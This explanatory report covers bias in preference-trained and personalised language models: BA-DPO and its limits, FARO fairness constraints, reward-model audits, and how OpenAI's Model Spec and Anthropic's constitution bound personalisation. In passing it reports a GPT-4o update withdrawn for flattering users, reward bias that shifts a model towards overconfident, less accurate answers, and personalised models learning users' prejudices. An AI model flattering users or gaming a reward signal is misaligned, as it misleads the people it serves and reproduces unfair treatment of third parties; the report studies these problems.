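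To get the loss, put these biased scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and then express $r$ through the language model's probabilities, as DPO does. The $Z(x)$ term cancels as before, and the bias term stays as it is. The loss for one judgement is

$$-\log\sigma\big(u+\theta_k\,[\delta(x,y_w)-\delta(x,y_l)]\big)$$

where $u$ is the quantity inside the logistic function in the ordinary DPO loss.

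If every $\theta_k$ is zero, this is DPO. Otherwise, training can fit a choice of Emily over Greg by changing the language model, which changes $u$, or by raising $\theta_k$. It adjusts both together. After training, developers discard the bias terms and generate text with the language model alone.

The bias term also makes the model learn less from choices that the bias could explain and more from choices that people made in spite of it. At the start of training, when $u$ is 0, DPO gives every judgement a weight of 0.5. For an annotator with $\theta_k=1$, BA-DPO gives a weight of 0.27 to a choice of Emily over Greg and 0.73 to a choice of Greg over Emily. If both answers have the attribute or neither does, the weight stays at 0.5.

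Developers can declare several attributes, each with its own bias terms. If they don't know who made each judgement, they can use one $\theta$ for everybody. If they do know, they can split each person's bias into a shared average and that person's deviation from it.

### What the judgements leave open

Suppose two annotators compare the same answer signed Emily and signed Greg. The first picks Emily 82% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.5, and the second picks her 62% of the time, a gap of 0.5. At least three explanations fit:

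- The signature makes no difference to quality, and the annotators have biases of 1.5 and 0.5 towards women's names.
- Emily's signature makes the answer better by 0.5. The first annotator has a bias of 1, and the second has none.
- Emily's signature makes it better by 1.5. The first annotator is unbiased, and the second has a bias of 1 against women's names.

The first annotator favours Emily by 1 point more than the second in every case. We can infer that difference from their choices, but not how much bias they share, because "everyone is biased towards Emily" and "Emily's answers are better" predict the same choices.

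Ferrara and colleagues prove this in general. For any number $c$, the changes

$$r(x,y)\to r(x,y)+c\,\delta(x,y),\qquad \theta_k\to\theta_k-c\ \text{ for every annotator}$$

leave the probability of every judgement exactly as it was. The differences between annotators are fixed if shared comparisons link them, directly or through a chain of other annotators. Each shared comparison must be between a text with the attribute and one without it. If the annotators fall into two groups with no such link, the judgements can't even show which group is more biased.

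The choice of $c$ strongly affects the trained model, because moving $c$ into the score multiplies the odds of writing the attribute by $\exp(c/\beta)$. In the second explanation, $c$ is 0.5, so with $\beta=0.1$ the model's odds of signing as Emily rise by a factor of 148.

By default, BA-DPO is meant to keep the attribute as common as it was in the reference model. Whether it does depends on training, because the loss doesn't favour any particular split of the shared preference between the bias terms and the language model. The bias terms have to absorb that preference first. When the researchers trained a small model with a learning rate four times higher, the method removed 72% of the shift towards women's names instead of 93%, although the estimated bias was almost the same. When each of 227 real annotators had an entirely separate bias term, the method removed only 17% of the extra length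 that DPO had added, because each term learned only from that person's judgements and moved too slowly. It removed 54% when the terms included a shared average.

Keeping the reference model's rate also keeps any bias that model already has. Developers can instead set a target, such as signing with women's names half the time. Ferrara and colleagues tested this on DPO models that gave women's names a probability of 96% and Black-coded names (names that readers tend to associate with Black people) 99%. They retrained the models on the models' own answers with the signatures swapped, using a fixed bias term and no annotators. The probabilities fell to 50% and 47%. But in one run, 69% of the signatures the model actually wrote still had a Black woman's name, because the text-generation settings favoured a few names.

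Half is a reasonable target for names, but there is no obvious fair length for an email. The researchers call the choice of attribute and target normative, and recommend involving the people it affects.

### The same problem with one user

A personal assistant may have only the manager's own judgements. Both drafts in each of her pairs go to the same tenant, so the tenant's name cancels out and can't be the declared attribute. The attribute has to combine tone and name, for example "a friendly draft to a tenant with an English name".

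Suppose she has judged many pairs of drafts, each pair with one friendly draft and one curt one. She picks the friendly draft 73% of the time for tenants with English names and 50% of the time for tenants with Muslim names. Her choices show that her total preference for friendly drafts to tenants with English names is 1 point, but not how much of it reflects quality and how much reflects bias.

| How much better friendly drafts are for tenants with English names | Her bias | Predicted share of friendly picks for Mr Clarke | Friendly drafts the trained model writes to Mr Clarke |
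|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 99% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 50% |

The last column assumes a neutral reference model and $\beta=0.1$, and counts only the two drafts. In all three rows, the model writes the friendly draft to Mr Hussain half the time. The rows fit her choices equally well, but the assistant from the first row treats the two men very differently, while the one from the last row treats them alike.

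With several annotators, a developer can tell from the judgements who is more biased than whom. With one user, there is nobody to compare her with, so the theorem leaves her whole bias undetermined, however much data there is. With eight choices, four for each group of tenants, the standard error on that 1-point total would be about 1.5, and with 10,000 choices it would be about 0.04. The developer would then know almost exactly how differently she treats the two groups, but still couldn't tell from her choices how much of the difference is taste and how much is prejudice.

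If friendly drafts must be equally good for every tenant, whatever their name, only the last row is possible. But nothing in her choices implies that fairness rule, which the developer has added. The difference could also have a reason unrelated to prejudice. For example, Mr Clarke may write warmly to her, while Mr Hussain prefers to keep things brief. A developer who can see the tenants' emails can check this explanation, but will still need a rule for any difference it doesn't account for.

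Adding other managers' judgements would show whether she is colder to tenants with Muslim names than they are. The theorem guarantees even this only if she judges some of the same pairs as they did, and an assistant that learns from her own correspondence wouldn't have such pairs. A reward model can compare similar emails, but only on the assumption that the same features make both of them good. The comparison also wouldn't reveal her coldness if most managers shared it.

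Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a few judgements from annotators known to be unbiased could settle the shared level. Someone would first have to establish that those annotators are unbiased. Asking the manager why she chose each draft might help, but Wu's experiment with swapped replies suggests that her answers would be unreliable.

### One term, learned or discarded

BA-DPO removes a term that multiplies a personal number by a feature. Many personalised models learn a term of the same form. In the weighted-sum models described earlier, a person's score includes a personal weight multiplied by a feature of the text. Barreto and colleagues use this form, as do *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and *FaST* (2025).

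| | BA-DPO | Personalised reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Term for person $k$ | $\theta_k\,\delta(x,y)$ | $w_k\,\phi(x,y)$ |
| Who or what picks the feature | Developers declare it | Usually training |
| Source of the personal number | Person $k$'s judgements | Person $k$'s judgements |
| What happens to the term after training | Developers discard it | The system uses it to choose texts |

If $\phi$ and $\delta$ are the same feature, the two methods estimate the same thing, whether a developer calls it a bias or a taste. A preference about length can easily be given either label. Ferrara and colleagues treat annotators' preference for long answers as a bias to remove, but an assistant that learned the manager's preference for short emails would be working as intended.

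The two goals therefore conflict only over which features a system may learn for each person. A developer has to decide this, because the judgements can't settle it. A weight on brevity and a weight on English names both improve the fit. *FaST* fixes a list of features first and then learns only each person's weights on them, so a developer could delete a feature from the list before the system learns from any user's choices. In models whose features have no names, it would be harder to find the one to delete, and several features together might stand in for it.

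Personalisation also removes a protection that pooled models have. Ferrara and colleagues prove that an ordinary language model can absorb the bias that annotators share but not their personal deviations, because it has no information about whose judgement it is predicting. A personalised model has that information, so it can also learn the deviations. If nine managers treat all tenants alike and the tenth doesn't, a pooled model will mostly learn from the nine, but the tenth manager's personal model can learn to write as that manager does.

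Forbidding a few features might make a model only slightly less useful to users. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part, much like the average and deviations in BA-DPO. On Community Alignment, the shared part raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points over the starting reward model, and deleting the personal part afterwards changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Fitting a personal part to five choices from a new user lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. But deleting every personal part would not make such a model fair, because any prejudice common to most annotators would remain in the shared part.

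### How much bias the method removes

Ferrara and colleagues ran their main test on the sixty simulated annotators described earlier. The first name in each signature signalled race as well as gender. The annotators fell into three groups of twenty, all of which favoured women's names on average. Two groups favoured Black-coded names, and the third slightly favoured White-coded ones.

The table shows the probability that a model gives to each kind of name in its signature. The small model has 0.5 billion parameters and the large one 8 billion.

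| Training | Small model, women's names | Small model, Black-coded names | Large model, women's names | Large model, Black-coded names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 52% | 47% | 52% |
| DPO | 96% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Group-robust DPO | 93% | 94% | 95% | 90% |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias term | 55% | 61% | 49% | 56% |
| BA-DPO, average plus deviations | 54% | 60% | 49% | 55% |

BA-DPO removed between 81% and 95% of the shift that DPO had caused. With signatures removed, its answers scored about as highly as DPO's on a separate reward model. Group-robust training, which like the method of Ramesh and colleagues gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, removed only 4% to 18%. It corrects for differences between groups, so it can treat each group fairly and still do very little to make the content fair when, as here, every group has the same bias towards women's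 names.

Those probabilities cover all 89 names in the test. The signatures that the small model wrote under ordinary settings improved less. After BA-DPO, 74% had women's names and 91% had Black-coded names. The reference model's figures were 61% and 79%, and DPO's were both nearly 100%. By this measure, BA-DPO removed about two-thirds of the gender shift and two-fifths of the race shift. The researchers prefer the probabilities because a few names dominate the signatures a model writes, but readers see only the signatures.

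The deviations made almost no difference to the trained model, as the theory predicts, but they described the annotators very accurately. With about 400 judgements per person, the estimated biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race. The small model also used the estimated biases to predict which of two answers with differently race-coded names an annotator would choose, and its accuracy rose from 65% to 75%. For the twenty annotators who tended to favour White-coded names, it rose from 50%, which is chance level, to 69%.

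The system now fits a group with less common preferences much better, which is a success by the measure most personalisation studies use. But those preferences are racial, and a personalised model that used the same estimates to generate text would reproduce them. Serving all groups equally well conflicts directly with producing fair content here, and a developer who looked only at prediction accuracy would choose the model that had learned the prejudice. The estimates are also sensitive, since a leaked list of users' racial biases could do harm. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating the estimates as personal data.

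The test with real annotators used MultiPref, with length as the declared attribute. A text counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other text in its pair. Annotators chose the long text in 73% of such pairs. DPO increased the average length of the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words), and BA-DPO reduced this to 335–341. BA-DPO removed 45% to 51% of the added length across the small and large models, and results were similar for a third model from another developer.

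Longer answers are sometimes better, so it is unclear whether removing half of the added length is too little. The researchers therefore also compared how well each model predicted annotators' choices when the texts differed in length and when they didn't. A model that has learned to favour longer texts should predict better when the lengths differ. DPO did better by 13 percentage points on the small model, while BA-DPO did better by at most 2. An older method that penalises length removed 77% to 89% of the added length, but it overcorrected and began to favour shorter texts.

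These results are good evidence that BA-DPO can remove a known, shared bias that a program can detect in the text. The simulated annotators followed exactly the formula the method assumes, so the test with names couldn't show how well it works when real prejudice doesn't follow that formula. The test with real annotators covered only length and formatting. Nobody has yet tested the method with real people's judgements on a social attribute such as gender, race or dialect.

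### Biases that nobody declared

BA-DPO corrects only the attributes that developers declare. When Ferrara and colleagues declared gender but not race, the probability of a Black-coded name stayed at 99%. The correction for gender removed only 28% of the shift, because the undeclared bias still made the model favour Black women's names, which raised the share of women's names.

In the manager's case, a developer might declare her friendlier tone towards tenants with English names as a bias, but miss that she also offers them earlier repair dates. The assistant would then write to everyone in the same tone but still offer Mr Hussain a later visit.

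Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to produce high-scoring answers while penalising length. The answers got shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. The reward model evidently scored confident answers highly, and once extra length stopped raising the score, training pushed the model towards confidence instead.

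Ordinary tests can miss this because developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of texts, while training leads the language model to write new kinds of text. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that has shifted the bias elsewhere or gone too far, even if the developer knows the true quality of every text. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to rule out the other two outcomes.

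They recommend testing the correction on at least two starting models, checking the texts each model then produces and measuring side effects such as changes in length, confidence and flattery. Ferrara and colleagues examined newly written texts, including their length and judged quality, but didn't measure confidence or factual accuracy. A personalised system would need such checks for many users, since a correction that works with one person's weights may shift the bias elsewhere with another's.

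### Fairness constraints on the reward model

Instead of declaring an attribute of the text, developers can limit how differently a reward model treats groups. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, propose a method of this kind called FARO. For each group $i$, it calculates $q_i$, the average probability that the reward model gives to the text people actually chose. Under the simplest version of the constraint, demographic parity, no two groups may differ by more than a tolerance $\gamma$:

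$$|q_i-q_j|\le\gamma$$

Training minimises the standard Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty for breaking the limit, and the penalty grows while the gap stays too large. A second version, equalised odds, compares the groups separately on pairs the model ranks correctly and those it ranks wrongly. A third, called counterfactual fairness, compares them only within categories that may legitimately matter, such as age bands. Despite its name, it doesn't involve changing anyone's identity and comparing the results.

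These constraints can promote equal service, but they don't necessarily remove prejudice. For example, a manager might pick the friendly draft 73% of the time for tenants with English names and the curt draft 73% of the time for tenants with Muslim names. A reward model that learns this pattern perfectly gives her choices an average probability of 61% for both groups of tenants. Because the averages are equal, the model satisfies demographic parity while copying her prejudice in full. If the groups consist of users instead of tenants, a system with one user has no second group to compare.

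Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, with groups based on demographic data, and tested them on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. Some of the questions don't contain enough information to answer, so a model may rely on stereotypes. On those questions, the bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma 2 2B in the best version, from 11.9 to 9.0 for Phi-3 Mini and from 11.4 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Accuracy on the same questions fell by less than a point for Gemma and Qwen, and rose by nearly 4 points for Phi.

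The improvement was measured against the original language models, not against reward models trained on PRISM without the constraint, so some of it may come from PRISM itself. It is also unclear why predicting different groups' choices equally well should reduce stereotypes in answers, since serving groups equally well is different from producing fair content.

The researchers also argue that a fairer reward model always leads to a language model that is at least as fair, apart from a small error. Their proof relies on smaller disparities in the scores producing smaller disparities in the trained model. A simple example casts doubt on that step. Suppose a reward model gives the chosen text a 70% probability on every pair from one group. For a second group, it gives 90% on half the pairs and 50% on the rest. Both averages are 70%, so demographic parity holds exactly. With a neutral reference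 model and $\beta=0.1$, the trained model would write the chosen text almost every time for the first group but only about 75% of the time for the second.

FARO's guarantees are also weakest where data are scarce. One part of the possible error shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements from the smallest group, so halving that part requires four times as many.

### Testing reward models for group differences

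Before correcting a reward model, developers need to know whether it treats groups differently. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, tested eight reward models on abstracts of research papers from eight disciplines, including physics, economics and computer science. Each model scored the real abstracts of 2,000 papers per discipline as responses to a prompt that gave the paper's title and asked for an abstract. The researchers assumed that expert authors in every field write equally good abstracts, so a fair model should give every discipline the same average score. All eight models showed statistically significant differences between disciplines.

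Unlike a changed-cue test, this test works even when different groups ask different questions. But its groups are academic disciplines, so it provides no direct evidence about gender, race or dialect.

Comparing average scores has a more basic problem. Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a reward model could add 5 points to the score of every economics abstract without changing what a language model trained on those scores would write. Song and colleagues also report the largest gap between disciplines as a percentage of the average score, which depends on where the model's scale has its zero. If two disciplines average 1 and 2 points, the gap is 67% of the overall average. Adding 10 points to both scores reduces it to 9%. The finding that the two top-ranked reward models were also the fairest is based on this percentage. Comparing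 accuracy on pairs of texts, as Mire and colleagues did for African American English, avoids the problem.

"Fairness" can also mean quite different things in this literature. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) uses it mainly for correcting reward models that favour long answers or certain categories of task, and includes only a simple check for social bias.

### Balancing the examples in the prompt

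Before most of this work on reward models, researchers had tried to make few-shot systems fairer by choosing which examples to put in the prompt. *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models* (Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 12 models, all now old. The tasks were recognising toxic posts, identifying people's occupations from their biographies and classifying tweets as happy or sad. Each prompt contained either no examples or ten.

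Fairness here is 100 minus the largest gap in a model's accuracy between groups, in percentage points. The table shows averages over all 12 models.

| Examples in the prompt | Toxic posts | Occupations | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 |
| Ten at random | 78.9 | 88.2 | 97.1 |
| Ten from the same group as the test item | 80.0 | 89.2 | 94.6 |
| Ten balanced across groups | 82.2 | 89.6 | 96.8 |

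Models given balanced examples were slightly fairer than those given random ones on two tasks, but less fair than those given no examples. Adding random examples made models more accurate in about 70% of cases and less fair in about 60%. Models given no examples appeared fairer partly because some of them performed badly for everybody, which keeps the gap between groups small.

These were classification tasks with correct answers, whereas a person's taste has no correct answer. A personalised system also can't replace a user's choices with fairer ones without misrepresenting what they want. It could at most balance the prompt by including four of the manager's choices about tenants with English names and four about tenants with Muslim names. But if she had picked friendly drafts for the first four and curt drafts for the others, the balanced prompt would only make the pattern easier for the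 model to copy.

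## Limits that developers set on what users can personalise

A manager's choices can't show which of her preferences an assistant should serve, so somebody has to decide that in advance. Several leading developers do this in a published document that leaves some features of a text to the user and fixes others for everyone. The document also ranks the sources of instructions to establish which the model should follow when they conflict. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that developers have had little independent guidance on how to write such a document.

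### OpenAI's order of authority

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it seven times. In the October 2025 edition, every rule has one of five levels (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Don't demean protected groups |
| System | OpenAI | Speak only in the preset voice |
| Developer | Companies that build products on the model | Don't give definitive legal or medical advice |
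| User | The user, by asking explicitly | Take an objective view of contested questions |
| Guideline | The user, explicitly or by implication | Don't swear |

The difference between the last two levels matters most for personalisation. A hint, including one from the user's history, can override a guideline, but only an explicit request can override a user-level rule. For example, a model asked to talk like a realistic pirate may swear. Eight choices between drafts count as history, so a system that follows the Spec can learn from them that the manager likes short emails, but not that she wants one-sided answers about rent control. The Spec also prohibits personalisation in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products from overriding any rule above the guideline level.

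Read literally, that limit conflicts with another passage, which lets users customise the objectivity rule to match their preferred viewpoints even though the rule sits one level above the guidelines. The most sensible reading is that the limit applies to what the product infers about people, and that users can still customise the rule by asking directly. It is less clear how to treat an instruction that someone saved in their settings two years ago and has since forgotten.

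In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept the five levels of authority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier one and found the order of authority essentially the same. The red-line principles, which include the limit on personalisation, hadn't changed either.

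### Style, opinions and memory

The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec gives users more control over style. The previous edition told the model to be warm, to format text with Markdown and to be brief and conversational in speech, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the two editions. OpenAI has now removed most such rules and expects users' preferences to take their place.

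The limits on personalising opinions are stricter. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. This addresses the risk that a model trained on someone's choices becomes more likely to agree with them.

The line between style and values is disputed. The rules that OpenAI retired as style guidance included one that told the model to love humanity. Mowshowitz objects that this rule was never about style and would have preferred OpenAI to give it more authority.

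Under a new section on memory, the model should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat them, but it should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred. 日本時事新聞 describes an example in which a user who once asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait. It would break the rules by simply placing the order or by flatly refusing.

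Some of the methods in this report would make it hard to meet the requirement to separate statements from inferences. A system that keeps the manager's choices as examples or written rules can label each one as stated or inferred. A user vector such as (0.9, −0.4) combines the two, so nobody can tell which part came from something she said.

Under the 2025 edition, the model should also assume, when a request is ambiguous, that the user's goals and preferences resemble those of an average, reasonable person. This saves most people from needless questions, but it also favours common tastes, and a similar statistical bias makes personalised models less accurate for minority users. Any instruction, even an implicit one, overrides the assumption, but people with unusual tastes have to give more instructions than everyone else.

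### Prejudice and stereotypes

Two root rules in the 2025 edition deal directly with prejudice. One forbids hateful content about protected groups, including any language that demeans or dehumanises them, with exceptions for contexts such as education and analysis. The other requires the model to uphold fairness. When it helps someone make a decision, it must not favour people because of demographic traits unless the law or the context requires it, and it must apply the same standards to similar cases. OpenAI's example, which is effectively a changed-cue test, is that a proof of Pythagoras' theorem deserves the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria.

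The examples show how narrowly the model should intervene. If a user asks for an advert for a flatmate who is fun and active, and adds "No white people," the model should write the advert, leave out the exclusion and explain why. If the user excludes parents instead, the model should comply. The list of protected groups includes race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, and ends with "etc.", so it is unclear under the Spec whether an advert could exclude, say, people who receive housing benefit.

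Insults unrelated to a protected trait fall under a weaker, user-level rule, so a short, balding professor can ask the model for jokes about being short and bald. The Spec doesn't list stereotypes as a separate category. The ban on demeaning language covers contemptuous stereotypes, but it is unclear which rule covers a model that assumes, without saying so, that an older user dislikes online videos. The fairness rule, under which the model should ignore irrelevant details, comes closest.

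### Anthropic's constitution and the settings menu

Anthropic relies more on its model's judgement than OpenAI does. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a long document, used in training, that describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model, Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

Under the constitution, Anthropic still sets the outer limits, businesses that build on Claude can adjust its behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further within what the business allows. Users can ask for blunt feedback or crude language, for example. On contested political questions, Claude's default is to give balanced information in neutral terms and not to volunteer its own opinions. Businesses can't use Claude to discriminate illegally against their own users. But demeaning text isn't on the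 short list of things Claude must never do, which concerns extreme harms such as weapons of mass destruction, so Claude has to weigh a request for demeaning text against the harm it would do. Its answer is therefore harder to predict than it would be under a root rule, though judgement can also cover cases that no rule describes.

Product settings mostly cover features that both companies let users change. At the end of 2025, people could give ChatGPT a preset personality such as Professional, Friendly or Efficient, and adjust its warmth, enthusiasm and use of emoji. They could delete saved memories, turn memory off or open a temporary chat that ignored it. Claude had preset writing styles, including Formal and Concise, and could create a new one from a sample of the user's writing. Neither product's presets included a prejudice or a political slant, but both products accepted free-text instructions,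 which can ask for anything, so the written rules are still needed.

One advantage of a setting is that the system doesn't have to learn the manager's preferences from the drafts she picked for Mr Hussain. If she selects a concise style, every tenant gets short emails.

### One request, worked through

Suppose a letting agent has judged twenty pairs of notes to landlords. The agent nearly always chose the shorter, more formal note. When the notes were about a Romani family, the agent also tended to choose the version that called such families dishonest. The agent now asks for a note to a landlord about three families who have applied for a flat, one of them Romani.

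The table applies OpenAI's rules, with the 2026 edition for style and opinions and the 2025 edition for prejudice.

| Preference | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short, formal notes | Style, left to the user | Honoured without asking |
| Notes that take the landlord's side on housing policy | Objectivity, user level | Honoured only if the agent asks for it |
| Calling Romani families dishonest | Hateful content, root level | Refused, even if the agent asks for it |
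| Advising against a family because it is Romani | Fairness, root level | Refused, even if the agent asks for it |
| A colder tone about Romani families | Unclear | Unclear |

The model follows the agent's history on length and formality, because nothing in the request contradicts it. The same history shows a preference for demeaning descriptions, but a root rule forbids them, and no history or instruction can change that rule. The model therefore doesn't need to work out whether the agent was prejudiced or careless. It writes a short, formal note that describes all three families by the same standards, such as income and references.

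Under Anthropic's constitution, the agent would probably get much the same note, but no fixed step would stop the demeaning description. Claude would have to decide that the harm to the family outweighs the agent's wishes.

The Spec doesn't say whether the model should tell the letting agent that it is ignoring part of what it has learned. In the advert example, the user asked for the exclusion, so the model explains why it left the exclusion out, but the letting agent hasn't asked for a demeaning description this time. Staying silent avoids an accusation that may be wrong, but then the agent doesn't know that the system has recorded a possible prejudice.

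The 2025 edition also leaves a gap for text that the agent supplies. It lets the model translate, summarise or correct a user's own text, even text the model couldn't have written itself, provided that the model adds nothing objectionable. If the agent pastes in a rambling note that calls the family dishonest and asks for a shorter, more formal version, this exception seems to allow it. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the content, so rewriting it adds little harm. That holds for a translation read in private, but a family could lose its flat because of a polished note to a landlord.

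The last row of the table matters most, because it is also the first property manager's case. Her emails to Mr Hussain are curter than those to Mr Clarke, but none contains an insult, and each would pass a check for hateful content. The fairness rule calls for the same standards in similar situations, but it is written for decisions, and the model can detect a breach only by comparing one email with what it would have written to someone else. The 2026 edition adds a duty to consider everyone whom the model's work affects and to follow the social and professional norms of the setting. That duty could cover Mr Hussain, if the model detects the difference in tone. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new edition is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, and so teach little about difficult cases like this one.

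Banning the worst texts does little to reduce subtler differences in treatment. Suppose drafts vary evenly in friendliness from 0 (insulting) to 1 (warm), and a personal reward model picks the friendliest of nine drafts for Mr Clarke and the coldest of nine for Mr Hussain. On average, Mr Clarke's email scores 0.9 and Mr Hussain's 0.1, a gap of 0.8. If a rule bans everything below 0.1 and the model picks from nine permitted drafts, the averages become 0.91 and 0.19, a gap of 0.72. The ban protects Mr Hussain from insults but removes only a tenth of the difference in treatment. To remove the rest, a developer would have to limit what the system learns, so that the tenant's name doesn't influence the choice of draft.

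### Who should set the limits

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) make the best-known academic proposal for such limits in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*. They first object that pooled training lets companies and a small group of crowdworkers define good behaviour for everybody. Personalisation could correct this, but it brings its own risks.

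| | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| For the user | Efficiency, autonomy, a more empathetic assistant | Over-reliance, loss of privacy, profiling, reinforcement of the user's own biases |
| For society | Inclusion, wider representation, more participation in shaping models | Polarisation, malicious use, unequal access |

One proposal divides control over personalisation among three parties. National or international authorities would set restrictions for every system, for example on illegal content. Companies would add restrictions or requirements for their own products, and users would tailor the model within those limits. OpenAI's order of authority is similar, except that OpenAI writes the top level itself.

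One objection is that such limits impose the majority's values. Legislatures answer to voters, so they could ban a minority's way of speaking or joking because it offends most people. Laws also differ between countries, and some governments would use the top tier to silence critics. Letting companies decide avoids these problems, but people could then object that a few unelected private firms control what hundreds of millions of people may ask for.

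Competition is a partial answer. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI gives developers broad latitude because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose business. This may protect the letting agent, who can switch to another assistant. It does not protect the Romani family, who are not customers, and it could reward the company with the loosest rules. The argument for fixed limits is therefore strongest where a preference harms people other than the user. It supports a firm rule against demeaning applicants for a flat much better than a rule about swearing, where only the user is affected.

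### What developers did when the public disagreed

Anthropic ran the most detailed public exercise of this kind. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The voting software sorted people into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that did.

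This rule gives a small group much more power than a simple count does. Suppose one group has 800 members and the other has 200. If 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one support a statement, that statement has 78% support overall but scores 0.27. A statement that 70% of each group supports has 70% support overall but scores 0.49, so it ranks higher.

The researchers built the public's constitution from statements with high scores and left out those that split the groups, such as whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. A model trained on this constitution showed less social bias on BBQ, the stereotype test used in the FARO study, than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics. The method gives both groups a fair say, because neither can outvote the other. But it drops the questions that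 divide them, and the model still has to respond when a user raises one.

OpenAI has kept the final decision on the rules in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the first edition, described a plan to consult a globally representative range of stakeholders. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that a pilot study gathered feedback from more than 1,000 users for the February 2025 edition. In August 2025, OpenAI published a survey of over 1,000 people from several countries, who ranked possible answers to contentious requests. Their views mostly matched the Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some rules and declined to change others.

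One change OpenAI declined was to allow political messages tailored to an individual, which some participants wanted. The October 2025 edition gives the example of a parent of young daughters who plans to vote for one candidate and asks the model to change their mind. The model may give general arguments for the other candidate and information on topics the parent cares about, but it shouldn't tailor the persuasion to the parent, even at the parent's request. OpenAI's reason is that if users could request this for themselves, anyone could get round the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

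Consultation of this kind is better at finding rules that most people accept than at settling disputed ones. The results also depend on who takes part, since Lerner and colleagues found that judgements about unequal treatment vary with education and politics. With the 2026 edition, OpenAI is again asking for comments. It wants to know where people disagree with the balance it has struck, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

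### How closely models follow the rules

These documents describe how developers intend their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users, although the Spec already had a rule against flattery when the update came out.

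OpenAI has also measured how well its models follow the Spec. Among earlier models, those that reason before they answer, such as o3, did clearly better than those that don't, such as GPT-4o. Later GPT-5 models of both kinds score in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. OpenAI cautions that some improvement was to be expected, because the Spec had changed since the older models were trained.

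An overall score can't show whether the limits on personalisation hold. It combines rules about honesty, safety and quality of work, so a score of 87 could reflect failures mainly on minor matters or mainly on fairness. Checking the fairness rule requires a changed-cue test. For a personalised assistant, the tester should first give the model a realistic history of choices, including some prejudiced ones, because a model that treats Mike and Maria alike in a fresh conversation may stop doing so after seeing twenty choices by a user who treats them differently.
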